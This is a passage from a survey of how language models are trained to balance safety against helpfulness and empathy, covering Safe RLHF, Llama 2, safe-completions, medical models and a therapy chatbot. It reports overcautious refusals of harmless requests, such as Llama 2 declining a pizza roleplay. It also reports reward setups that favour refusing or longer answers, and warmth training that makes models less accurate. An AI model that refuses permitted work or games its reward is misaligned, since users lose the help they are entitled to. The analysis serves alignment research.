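Yang and colleagues tested Zhongjing on 1,000 held-out dialogues, a separate set of 6,000 single questions, and 200 adversarial questions designed to provoke unsafe or unethical answers. Human experts judged safety, and GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency together. The experts could consult GPT-4's verdicts on safety, which saved time but made their judgments less independent. GPT-4's instructions contained the same order of priorities as the training, so the tests measured how well the model had learned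 that order, not whether the order was right.

Zhongjing beat HuatuoGPT, the best earlier Chinese medical model, on all three criteria. It did about as well as ChatGPT in most comparisons but trailed it on safety. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's size, which they put at about 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT's caution may be another reason. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has had red, peeling hands and feet for five months. ChatGPT replied that it was not a doctor, recommended seeing one, and gave general skin-care advice. Yang and colleagues considered this answer relatively safe but thought it lacked the diagnostic advice they would expect from a professional.

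They also compared versions of Zhongjing with and without RLHF. Safety and answer length improved most, while professionalism and fluency improved only slightly. They attribute the small gains to the earlier model already being good at medicine. The priority order may be another reason, because lower-priority abilities decide a comparison only when the higher ones are tied, so the reward model may have had less data from which to learn them. The "I don't know" replies could account for some of the safety gain, but the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the rankings.

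The longer answers make these results harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues treat length as a rough measure of how much information an answer contains, and a longer answer has more room for warnings, which would improve safety. But the annotation rules also told doctors to mark down overly brief answers, so the reward model may have learned to reward length itself. *SPA* corrects for length in training because models otherwise favor unnecessarily long answers and may equate helpfulness with length. Yang and colleagues describe no such correction. The safety gain is harder to dismiss than the others because experts judged it and each extra sentence could introduce an error. Comparing answers of similar length would have made it much more convincing.

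### Writing the order into training

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 score each criterion separately and apply the order of priorities by formula. *SPA* does this without human judges. The model grades its own answers from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness, then writes an improved answer. In each training pair, the preferred answer is either more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as graded by GPT-4o. When pairs were instead ranked by a weighted sum with 90% of the weight on harmlessness, harmlessness also reached 9.90, but helpfulness reached only 6.17.

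It is less clear that the order itself produced the gain. SPA keeps a question only if the improved answer beats all the others on both criteria, so many of its pairs contain no conflict. It also weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' total scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 6 and 8. The first wins under the priority order, but both total 14, so the pair gets zero weight in training, even though a priority order is meant to settle this kind of conflict.

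*EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to propose scientific ideas, has a more obvious problem. As printed, its reward formula can give a worse idea a higher reward. Its checklist has five primary and four secondary items. Once an idea meets at least four primary items, the reward counts only the primary ones. Until then it counts all nine, so that the model has more to learn from early in training. With one point per item, an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items scores 7, while an idea that meets all nine scores 5.

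Two recent systems in medicine and care apply a strict order only to the highest priorities. *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to question simulated patients. An AI grader scores each reply from −5 to 5 on eight criteria. A negative score for safety makes the reward −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy makes it −0.75. Any other reply gets a weighted average of all eight scores, with a weight of 1 for safety and 0.5 for empathy, rescaled to between −1 and 1.

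These levels don't overlap. A reply that barely passes on safety, reasoning and accuracy and gets the lowest score on everything else still earns about −0.52, more than any reply that fails one of the three. But among replies that pass all three, high scores can make up for low ones. For example, a reply with 0 for safety and full marks elsewhere earns 0.84. The rule is therefore closer to a safety limit followed by a weighted sum than to a full priority order.

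When Lai and colleagues removed the penalties for failing and kept only the weighted average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, while the communication score hardly changed. With 500 test cases, that is a rise from about four unsafe replies to nine, too few to put much trust in the size of the effect.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a caregiver model on conversations with simulated dementia patients. They ranked the conversations in a group on measures such as progress with the care task and changes in the patient's distress, then added up five rank scores, each between −1 and 1. An unsafe conversation got a fixed penalty instead of this total. Since the lowest possible total is −5, the penalty has to be larger than 5 to guarantee that an unsafe conversation scores lower than any safe one.

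Adding this veto to an existing method cut unsafe conversations from 7.6% to 2.8%, but care quality fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. Song and colleagues then added the veto to a version with rank scoring and feedback on every turn. Unsafe conversations fell from 6.8% to 2.1%, and care quality stayed at 0.82. Strict safety may therefore reduce care quality less when the rest of the training signal is more informative, although an AI judge produced all these scores.

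*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek et al., 2025) applies the order when the model generates an answer. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracts the largest resulting parameter changes from the original model. A reward model then steers the choice of words according to the user's weights for empathy, truthfulness and three other values. Unlike Zhongjing's priorities, these weights can change without new feedback or retraining. The paper describes safety as a hard constraint, but this subtraction only makes harmful text less likely.

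*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that severe safety risks, legality and privacy may need hard or nearly hard limits, while fluency and style can usually be soft preferences. On that view, Zhongjing's doctors needed a strict rule for the abilities grouped under safety but could have traded off most of the others.

Explicit scores make the order of priorities easier to inspect and change, but in these systems AI models grade the answers instead of doctors. If Doctor-R1's grader, which has only 8 billion parameters, misses a dangerous drug interaction, no penalty applies and the reply can still earn a high reward. Zhongjing's doctors could miss it too, but at least two of them ranked the answers independently. Neither Lai and colleagues nor Song and colleagues trained a version on doctors' rankings, so it is unclear which approach misses more unsafe answers.

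## Llama 2, Safe RLHF and safe-completions: safety scored separately from helpfulness

Zhongjing's doctors weighed safety against the other criteria themselves and gave a single ranking. In the same year, teams at Meta and Peking University that were building general assistants asked annotators about safety and helpfulness separately, then combined the results with a formula. General assistants are often judged on only these two criteria. Accuracy and professionalism both count towards helpfulness, and safety mostly means not helping people do harm, although it can also cover bad advice to the user.

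### Why annotators judge the two separately

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023), gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The more helpful answer is complete and well organized, while the safer one refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator who has to say which is better must decide how much weight to give helpfulness and safety, and annotators decide this differently. When the team asked for one overall preference, annotators agreed about 62% of the time. With separate questions, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

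*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, argues that a single reward model may have a similar difficulty, because it would have to recognize malicious prompts as well as pick the better answer. Meta therefore trained one model for helpfulness and another for safety. On new comparisons of helpfulness, the helpfulness model matched the annotators' choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on comparisons of safety, at 64.5% for the safety model and 62.8% for the helpfulness model. The helpfulness model had also been trained on some of the safety data, which may explain the smaller gap.

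Meta's annotators followed different instructions for safety and helpfulness. For safety, they wrote a prompt meant to provoke a dangerous answer and chose the safer of two replies. For helpfulness, they judged how well a reply did what the user asked, so detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful.

Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the same answers in two stages. The annotators first marked each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotation team warned that workers might find the artificial separation of helpfulness from harmlessness hard to grasp, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. About 70 of 200 candidate annotators passed the entry test.

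The separation would be harder for doctors, who can't judge how helpful a wrong dose is while ignoring the danger. None of the 14 categories is specifically about bad medical advice, and the closest is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety.

### Llama 2: switching between two reward models

Meta's rule uses only one of the two scores for any answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, the combined score is

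$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness counts for nothing. On any other prompt, safety counts for nothing once it reaches 0.15.

Meta gives the example of an answer explaining how the organizers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, which scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The answer gets 0.21 if the prompt has a tag and 0.98 if it doesn't. The tag would also change which answer wins for the ibuprofen question. With a tag, the winner would be C, the answer that mostly sends the patient to a pharmacist. Without a tag, all four answers would clear the threshold, and A, which has no warning, would win on accuracy and professionalism.

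The threshold also misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers with safety scores below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would receive their helpfulness score as the reward. An unsafe answer can also receive a higher reward than a safe one. If its safety score is 0.14, its reward is 0.14, while a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10 receives only 0.10. Doctor-R1's fixed penalties prevent this.

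Meta then rescaled the result in two steps. The first, the logit, replaces a score $R$ with $\log(R/(1-R))$, which turns 0.98 into 3.9 and 0.21 into −1.3. The second, whitening, normally subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Meta found whitening important for keeping training stable and for balancing the reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The logit stretches the top of the scale, so going from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the reward about five times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues later recommended flattening the top instead.

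To test whether safety training reduces helpfulness, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose with each addition of safety data and the least safe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score hardly changed. Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, so the result shows that the two goals were compatible by the standards the company trained on.

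The average scores did not show that safety training made the model refuse some harmless requests. In one test, a user asked the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and invited her out for a slice. When trained without safety data, the model accepted happily and scored 0.84 for helpfulness. When trained with all the safety data, it declined and objected to the word "abomination". Its helpfulness score fell to 0.04, while its safety score rose from 0.58 to 0.70.

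Such false refusals became more common as Meta added safety data. They stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Medical questions may be closer to these, since a nurse who asks what dose of a drug would kill a child is probably trying to avoid giving it.

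### Safe RLHF: a penalty that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues set a safety limit instead of switching between scores. They train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way, and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings, so that more harmful answers get higher scores. Rankings determine only the gaps between scores, which isn't enough to set a limit, so the cost model is also trained on the safe and unsafe labels. Each label is treated as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero, so a positive cost means an answer is unsafe and a negative cost means it is safe.

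The ideal would be to maximize the reward while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee and limited the average cost instead. They turn the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, a positive number that sets how much each point of cost counts against each point of reward. Training increases

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}$$

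where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost. At any one moment this is a weighted sum, with a share of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for safety. The multiplier changes as training goes on, according to

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{C} - L)$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the recent average cost, $L$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. In the third round of training, the limit was −3, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $\lambda$ started at 1. Suppose the average cost is −1 at the first update and −5 at the second:

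| | Average cost | Distance above the limit | Multiplier afterwards | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.000 | 50.0% |
| First update | −1 | 2 | 1.083 | 52.0% |
| Second update | −5 | −2 | 0.993 | 49.8% |

At the first update, the model exceeds the safety limit, so the penalty rises. At the second, it is safer than required, so the penalty falls and training can give more weight to helpfulness. The larger the multiplier, the larger each adjustment to it. If the average cost stayed at −1, ten updates would raise the multiplier to about 4 and safety's share to 80%.

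The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran the procedure three times, collecting new judgments each time. From the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that worked to their prompt set. On the test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human judges' comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means beating Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. But the team built the test mainly from safety-related prompts, so the results are weaker evidence of helpfulness on everyday questions.

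Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged those models worse than Safe RLHF on the two qualities together. In theory, a developer who knew the multiplier's best final value could fix the weight there and reach the same policy. Safe RLHF does not require knowing this value in advance, and changing the weight during training may also help. Seven weights, with none between 1 and 2, are too few to separate these explanations for its better results.

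The limit still applies to an average, so very safe answers can make up for dangerous ones, as Peng and colleagues showed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later, stricter methods. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### When the penalty overshoots

The multiplier is updated from costs the model has already produced, so the penalty lags behind the model's behaviour. It can keep rising until the model is far too cautious, then fall until the model is unsafe again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that in simple problems of this type the standard updates spiral away from the solution. The average over all the steps still converges to the solution, but that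 is little help to a developer who releases only the last model.

Their smallest example has two possible answers, one useful but unsafe and the other safe but useless. The safety limit allows the useful answer 30% of the time. The starting model already gives it that often, so the best policy is to change nothing. Under the standard updates, the model kept swinging around this policy without settling on it.

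The remedy is to update the multiplier with a forecast of the cost. If the cost was 2 points above the limit at the last step and is 1 point above it now, the method extrapolates the fall and uses an excess of $2 \times 1 - 2 = 0$. The multiplier then stops rising before the cost reaches the limit.

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that with this correction the last policy converges to the best one, and that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof requires bounded rewards, a starting model that gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, and at least one policy that meets every limit by some margin. It also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer directly. For neural networks, they prove only that the last model ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on the errors in estimating each update.

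They tested the correction on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The corrected version met the safety limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety than the standard one. But they chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. Their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, while Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04, so the experiment doesn't show that the original training oscillated.

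Training was also highly unstable, without anyone provoking it, when Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that read images in *Safe RLHF-V*. They often couldn't tell whether the preference data, the settings or the method itself was at fault. They added a bound to stabilize it, and reported gains of about 34% on both safety and helpfulness.

### Does a safety limit cause over-refusal?

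In an experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), Safe RLHF produced a model that was not cautious enough. Their paper, *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, nonetheless repeats a common objection from earlier work that the method makes models too cautious. They trained Mistral-7B, another small model, in several ways and scored each version with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Harmlessness in this table is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

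| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

The model trained only for safety over-refused, rejecting most prompts. Safe RLHF made the model more helpful without changing its safety. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already so close to the limit that the penalty quickly faded. This is plausible, because their description of the method puts the limit at a cost of zero, and the starting model's average cost was −1.78, although 31% of its answers were harmful. A stricter limit, like the −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, might have kept the penalty in place. Whether a limit produces too much caution or too little seems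 to depend mainly on where the developer sets it.

Their own method, Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), has no limit. For each criterion, it computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters improves that criterion fastest. The gradient's length is the rate of that improvement. An older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Moving in that direction improves every criterion, unless the average has zero length, in which case no small change can improve them all.

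The older algorithm improves all criteria by the same amount, even if one of them has much more room to improve. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 2, the safety gradient has length 1, and they are at right angles. The shortest weighted average gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, and a small step then raises both equally. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length, so the rescaled gradients get equal weights and the step raises helpfulness twice as much as safety. The rationale is that the criterion with the longer gradient usually has more room to improve.

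In the experiment, GAPO was somewhat less helpful than training for helpfulness alone, but much safer than Safe RLHF. These scores come from the same models that supplied the training reward, but GPT-4o, prompted separately for helpfulness and safety, also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF on both. Still, 16% of GAPO's answers were harmful. The method is designed to find a good compromise between the two goals and cannot enforce a minimum level of safety, which a medical developer would probably want.

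A reward that favors refusing is a more direct cause of over-refusal. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one to study the effect. On a risky prompt, refusing scores 3 points and answering scores -3. On a harmless prompt, refusing scores -1.5 and answering scores 1.5. When a model can't distinguish the two, it maximizes its expected score by refusing whenever the estimated probability of risk is above one in three. On prompts labeled ambiguous, refusing scores 2 points and answering scores only 0.5, so refusing always scores higher.

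Developers can subtract points for needless refusals, but this penalty is hard to balance against the reward for safety. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the two were about the same size, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers. The paper's final reward therefore gives safety far more weight.

Another option is to reward a model's reasoning and its answer differently. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards the model for exploring dangerous readings of a prompt while it reasons, and for returning to a safe final answer. The resulting models refused less than models with standard safety training, which tended to cut such reasoning short.

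### Safe-completions: multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the reward for refusals, a method it used to train GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made it sensitive to wording. It gave full calculations when asked in neutral technical language for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused outright when the same request was worded more bluntly.

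The new reward depends on the answer instead. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ from 0 to 1, with 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy and values in between for borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response with a severe safety violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. A response can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by explaining clearly why it can't and offering a useful alternative. On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

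Adding points for safety and helpfulness can rank answers very differently from OpenAI's formula, under which an answer with a safety score of zero can't outscore any other. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 0.5 points for a safe answer to a sensitive but permissible question and 1 point for answering at all. In a plain sum of these points, an unsafe answer would earn 1 and a safe refusal 0.5.

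If helpfulness is the mean of accuracy and professionalism, and is then multiplied by safety, the four answers to the ibuprofen question score 0.38 (A), 0.49 (B), 0.52 (C) and 0.56 (D), so D ranks first and A last. A ranked above B when all three criteria were multiplied separately, because accuracy and professionalism were two factors against one for safety. Averaging them into one factor gives safety more influence.

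Multiplying the two scores enforces safety less strictly than OpenAI's stated aim of maximizing helpfulness within strict safety limits. A fully helpful answer that scores 0.6 for safety because of a minor violation gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness. Because good alternatives count as help, a model could also learn to redirect users whose questions it should simply answer, which is a politer form of over-refusal.

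Yuan and colleagues tested for both problems on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Many were dual-use questions, which have legitimate purposes but could also help someone do harm. In a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one with safe-completions. An AI grader found the second version safer on dual-use questions and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use questions, so it showed no sign of redirecting people needlessly. On malicious prompts, its helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, while safety advice or alternatives get higher marks, and the training rewarded the same things.

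GPT-5's safety gain over o3 was larger, at 9 percentage points on dual-use questions and 10 points on malicious prompts. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gain can't all be attributed to safe-completions. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

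Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. On prompts about illicit behavior, they judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These judgments are the best evidence that the gain in helpfulness was real, because they don't depend on an AI grader applying the company's own standards.

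None of these tests isolates the effect of the formula. The two controlled versions were also trained on different example answers before reinforcement learning began, and OpenAI did not compare multiplying the scores with using a weighted sum or a safety limit. The prompts were about crime, sexual content, hate and private data, where the danger is mostly misuse. A patient with an ulcer who asks about ibuprofen has no bad intentions, but an answer that omits a warning could harm him. The formula could handle this case only if the safety model detected the omission.

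Other developers have moved in the same direction. Ji and colleagues' safety grades already ranked a refusal that warns and explains above a bare one, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces the company Reflection's first open-weight model. It reports that Beam either refused or redirected the user on 88.9% of harmful requests, counting the two together. Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests, so nearly one in five went without a full answer. The harmless requests in a safety test probably look risky, so Llama 2's results on Meta's 210 borderline prompts are a fairer comparison than its 0.05% false-refusal rate on ordinary prompts.

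## A therapy chatbot: weighing empathy against safety

In psychotherapy, a kind reply can be dangerous, for instance if it agrees with a depressed user that things will never get better. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot to balance empathy and safety, using a version of DPO that accepts more than one criterion.

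### What patients wanted, and what the researchers added

The team surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the past two years. About a third were students at one Californian university, and the rest came from an online research platform. They ranked five qualities that patients value in a therapist: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for the patient's autonomy. Empathy came first for 62.7%, but respondents had to put one quality first even if they wanted all five. When the same people rated each quality out of 5, the averages were close, between 4.16 and 4.35.

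Safety was not on the list. The researchers added it because clinical practice requires it whether or not patients ask for it. This is sensible, since a patient in crisis may not want to hear about a hotline. But it means nobody asked patients how much empathy they would give up for safety, and the researchers chose the equal weights in the first experiment.

They then turned 150 of the survey responses into patient profiles for GPT-5 to play, 100 for training and 50 for testing. The starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. For each post, 50 simulated patients ranked the replies on every criterion. The team added up points for each position, from 10 for first place to −10 for last (a Borda count). The best and worst replies became a training pair. Pooling the votes produces one chatbot for everybody, although the paper's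 title describes the psychotherapy as personalized.

### How a safety score gets into DPO

DPO rests on a relation between a reward and the policy that is best for it. If $\pi$ is the best policy for a reward $r$, given the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the question, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same question. Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of $y^+$, minus the corresponding amount for $y^-$. The difference in reward is then $\beta\Delta$. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

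Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, starts from the same relation but makes $r$ a weighted sum of two rewards, here $w_e r_e$ for empathy and $w_s r_s$ for safety. Solving for the empathy reward gives

$$r_e = \frac{1}{w_e}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - w_s r_s\right]$$

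The training pairs record which reply was more empathetic, so the Bradley–Terry model applies to $r_e$. $Z$ cancels again, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_e}\Big[\beta\Delta - w_s\big(r_s(y^+) - r_s(y^-)\big)\Big]\right)$$

The new term, the weighted difference in safety, is called the margin and is calculated using a safety reward model that developers train beforehand and leave unchanged. MODPO adds only two lines of code to DPO. In Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments, it took about 4 hours of processor time per model, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum.

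Suppose a woman writes that she wants to stop taking her antidepressant because it makes her feel numb. Reply A warmly tells her to trust her instincts. Reply B is stiff, but warns her that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and suggests calling her prescriber. The simulated patients find A more empathetic, and the safety model scores it 2 points lower than B. If the weights are equal and training has just begun, so that $\Delta$ is zero, the first row of this table applies. The last column is the rate at which the loss falls as $\beta\Delta$ rises, so it measures how strongly the pair pushes the model towards the more empathetic reply.

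| Safety of the more empathetic reply | Value inside σ | Loss | Push towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower | 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 points higher | −2 | 2.13 | 1.76 |

At the start of training, a warm but unsafe winner therefore counts about a seventh as much as a warm and safe one.

The push in the first row is weak, but it still favours A. The model can shift towards B only if the data also include people who found B more empathetic. If 73% chose A and 27% chose B, the empathy gap would be one point, and the loss would be lowest at the weighted sum of the two gaps, $\beta\Delta = 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so training would make A less likely relative to B. Zhou and colleagues prove in general that MODPO has the same best policy as reinforcement learning on that sum. But the psychotherapy team had already pooled the 50 votes into a single winner,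 so the 27% would be missing from the training data. The safety model then works mainly by making some pairs count more than others.

### Two alternatives: a joint loss and averaged models

Beikzadeh and colleagues also designed a loss that needs no reward model. It takes one pair of replies ranked on empathy and one ranked on safety, and adds their $\Delta$ values inside a single σ:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta w_e \Delta_e + \beta w_s \Delta_s\big)$$

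If both pairs compare replies A and B, with A preferred for empathy and B for safety, then $\Delta_s = -\Delta_e$. With equal weights the two terms cancel, and the model learns nothing from them, however dangerous A is. If the pairs contain different replies, a large gain on one pair can make up for a lack of progress on the other.

For parameter merging, the team trained one copy of the model on the empathy pairs and another on the safety pairs, both with ordinary DPO, and averaged them:

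$$\theta = w_e\,\theta_e + w_s\,\theta_s$$

The method comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), who merged models trained for preferences such as simple wording or a friendly tone in *Personalized Soups*. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Model for All* that MODPO requires a new model for every set of weights, while merging requires one for every criterion, after which any mixture takes little extra computation.

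Averaging two models' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour. Jang and colleagues compared merged models with a single model trained on all the preferences together. The merged models had the higher average win rate when GPT-4 was the judge (55.2% against 52.5%), but the single model did better with human judges (58.7% against 55.3%).

### Empathy alone, or empathy with safety

In the first experiment, seven models replied to 600 new posts. Two of them, the original Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were untrained. GPT-5 again played the 50 test patients, who compared each pair of models' replies to each post and voted on which reply was more empathetic and which was safer.

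| Training | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO, empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Parameter merging | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitating empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

These are win rates against the other six models, so a safety figure of 47.8% doesn't mean that 47.8% of the replies were safe. If all seven models had missed every hint of suicide, their win rates would still average about 50%. MODPO's 62.6% means that its reply was usually the safer of two, but not necessarily safe enough to send to a patient.

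MODPO scored 16 points lower on empathy and about 15 points higher on safety than training on empathy alone. The joint loss was equally safe but less empathetic, and merging scored lower than both on both measures. MODPO was run at only one setting, with equal weights. Zhou and colleagues tried six settings in their safety experiments and found MODPO consistently better than merging, which makes its advantage over merging here more believable.

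A pure empathy objective could make a therapy chatbot less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user expressed sadness, as many people writing to a therapy chatbot would, the gap between the warm and original models reached 11.9 points. Training two of the models on cold replies instead left accuracy about the same or improved it, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors.

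In the psychotherapy study, Beikzadeh and colleagues report that all the trained versions improved on the untrained ones, so training on empathy alone seems to have produced a smaller gain in safety rather than a loss. The safety votes are hard to interpret, though, because GPT-4o did significantly worse on safety than the untrained Mistral, a far smaller model. Either GPT-4o handles these posts badly, or the votes GPT-5 casts while playing a patient measure something other than safety.

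*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) reports a clearer loss in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people make changes such as drinking less. When a client argues against changing, a good counsellor neither argues back nor drops the subject. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train three models not to argue back. All three became worse at keeping the goal in view, and only two became more attuned to the client. Training the models not to drop the subject had no effect, because they rarely did so anyway. A prompt alone improved attunement without weakening focus on the goal, which suggests that the harm came from optimizing one criterion rather than from attunement itself.

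### Five more criteria, and most of the safety lead disappears

The second experiment used all five qualities from the survey, plus safety. The training pairs were still based on empathy, and the margin came from reward models for the other criteria. For comparison, the team trained one version without active listening and another on safety and the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (give enough information, be truthful, be relevant, be clear). The simulated patients now voted on safety and which reply they preferred overall.

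The version with all six criteria won 74.1% of its comparisons on overall preference. The Grice version won 56.9%, and the untrained Mistral won 1.1%. So criteria from therapy research worked better than general rules for conversation, at least for patients whose profiles listed how much they valued those criteria.

On safety, the six-criteria version had an average win rate of 52.3% and Mistral 46.8%, but the difference was not significant. These averages depend on the opponents, which had changed since the first experiment, so direct contests with Mistral are a fairer comparison. On safety in these contests, MODPO won 69.8% and lost 29.7% with two criteria, but won about 54% and lost about 46% with six. The six-criteria lead is close to the smallest that a significance test can distinguish from chance on 600 posts. Most of MODPO's safety advantage over Mistral was therefore gone with six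 criteria, though some may have remained.

Beikzadeh and colleagues explain this as dilution, in which training pressure is spread over more objectives. Safety had half the weight in the first experiment, and six equal weights would leave it a sixth. The new criteria also tend to agree with one another. The team left active listening out of one version because its training pairs overlapped so much with those of the other criteria. A warm reply will probably score well on several criteria at once, so the same quality is rewarded more than once.

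The two antidepressant replies show what this can do. Suppose A leads B by one point on each of the five therapeutic criteria and trails by two on safety:

| Weights | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Empathy 1/2, safety 1/2 | −0.5 |
| Six criteria, 1/6 each | +0.5 |
| Safety 1/2, the other five 1/10 each | −0.5 |

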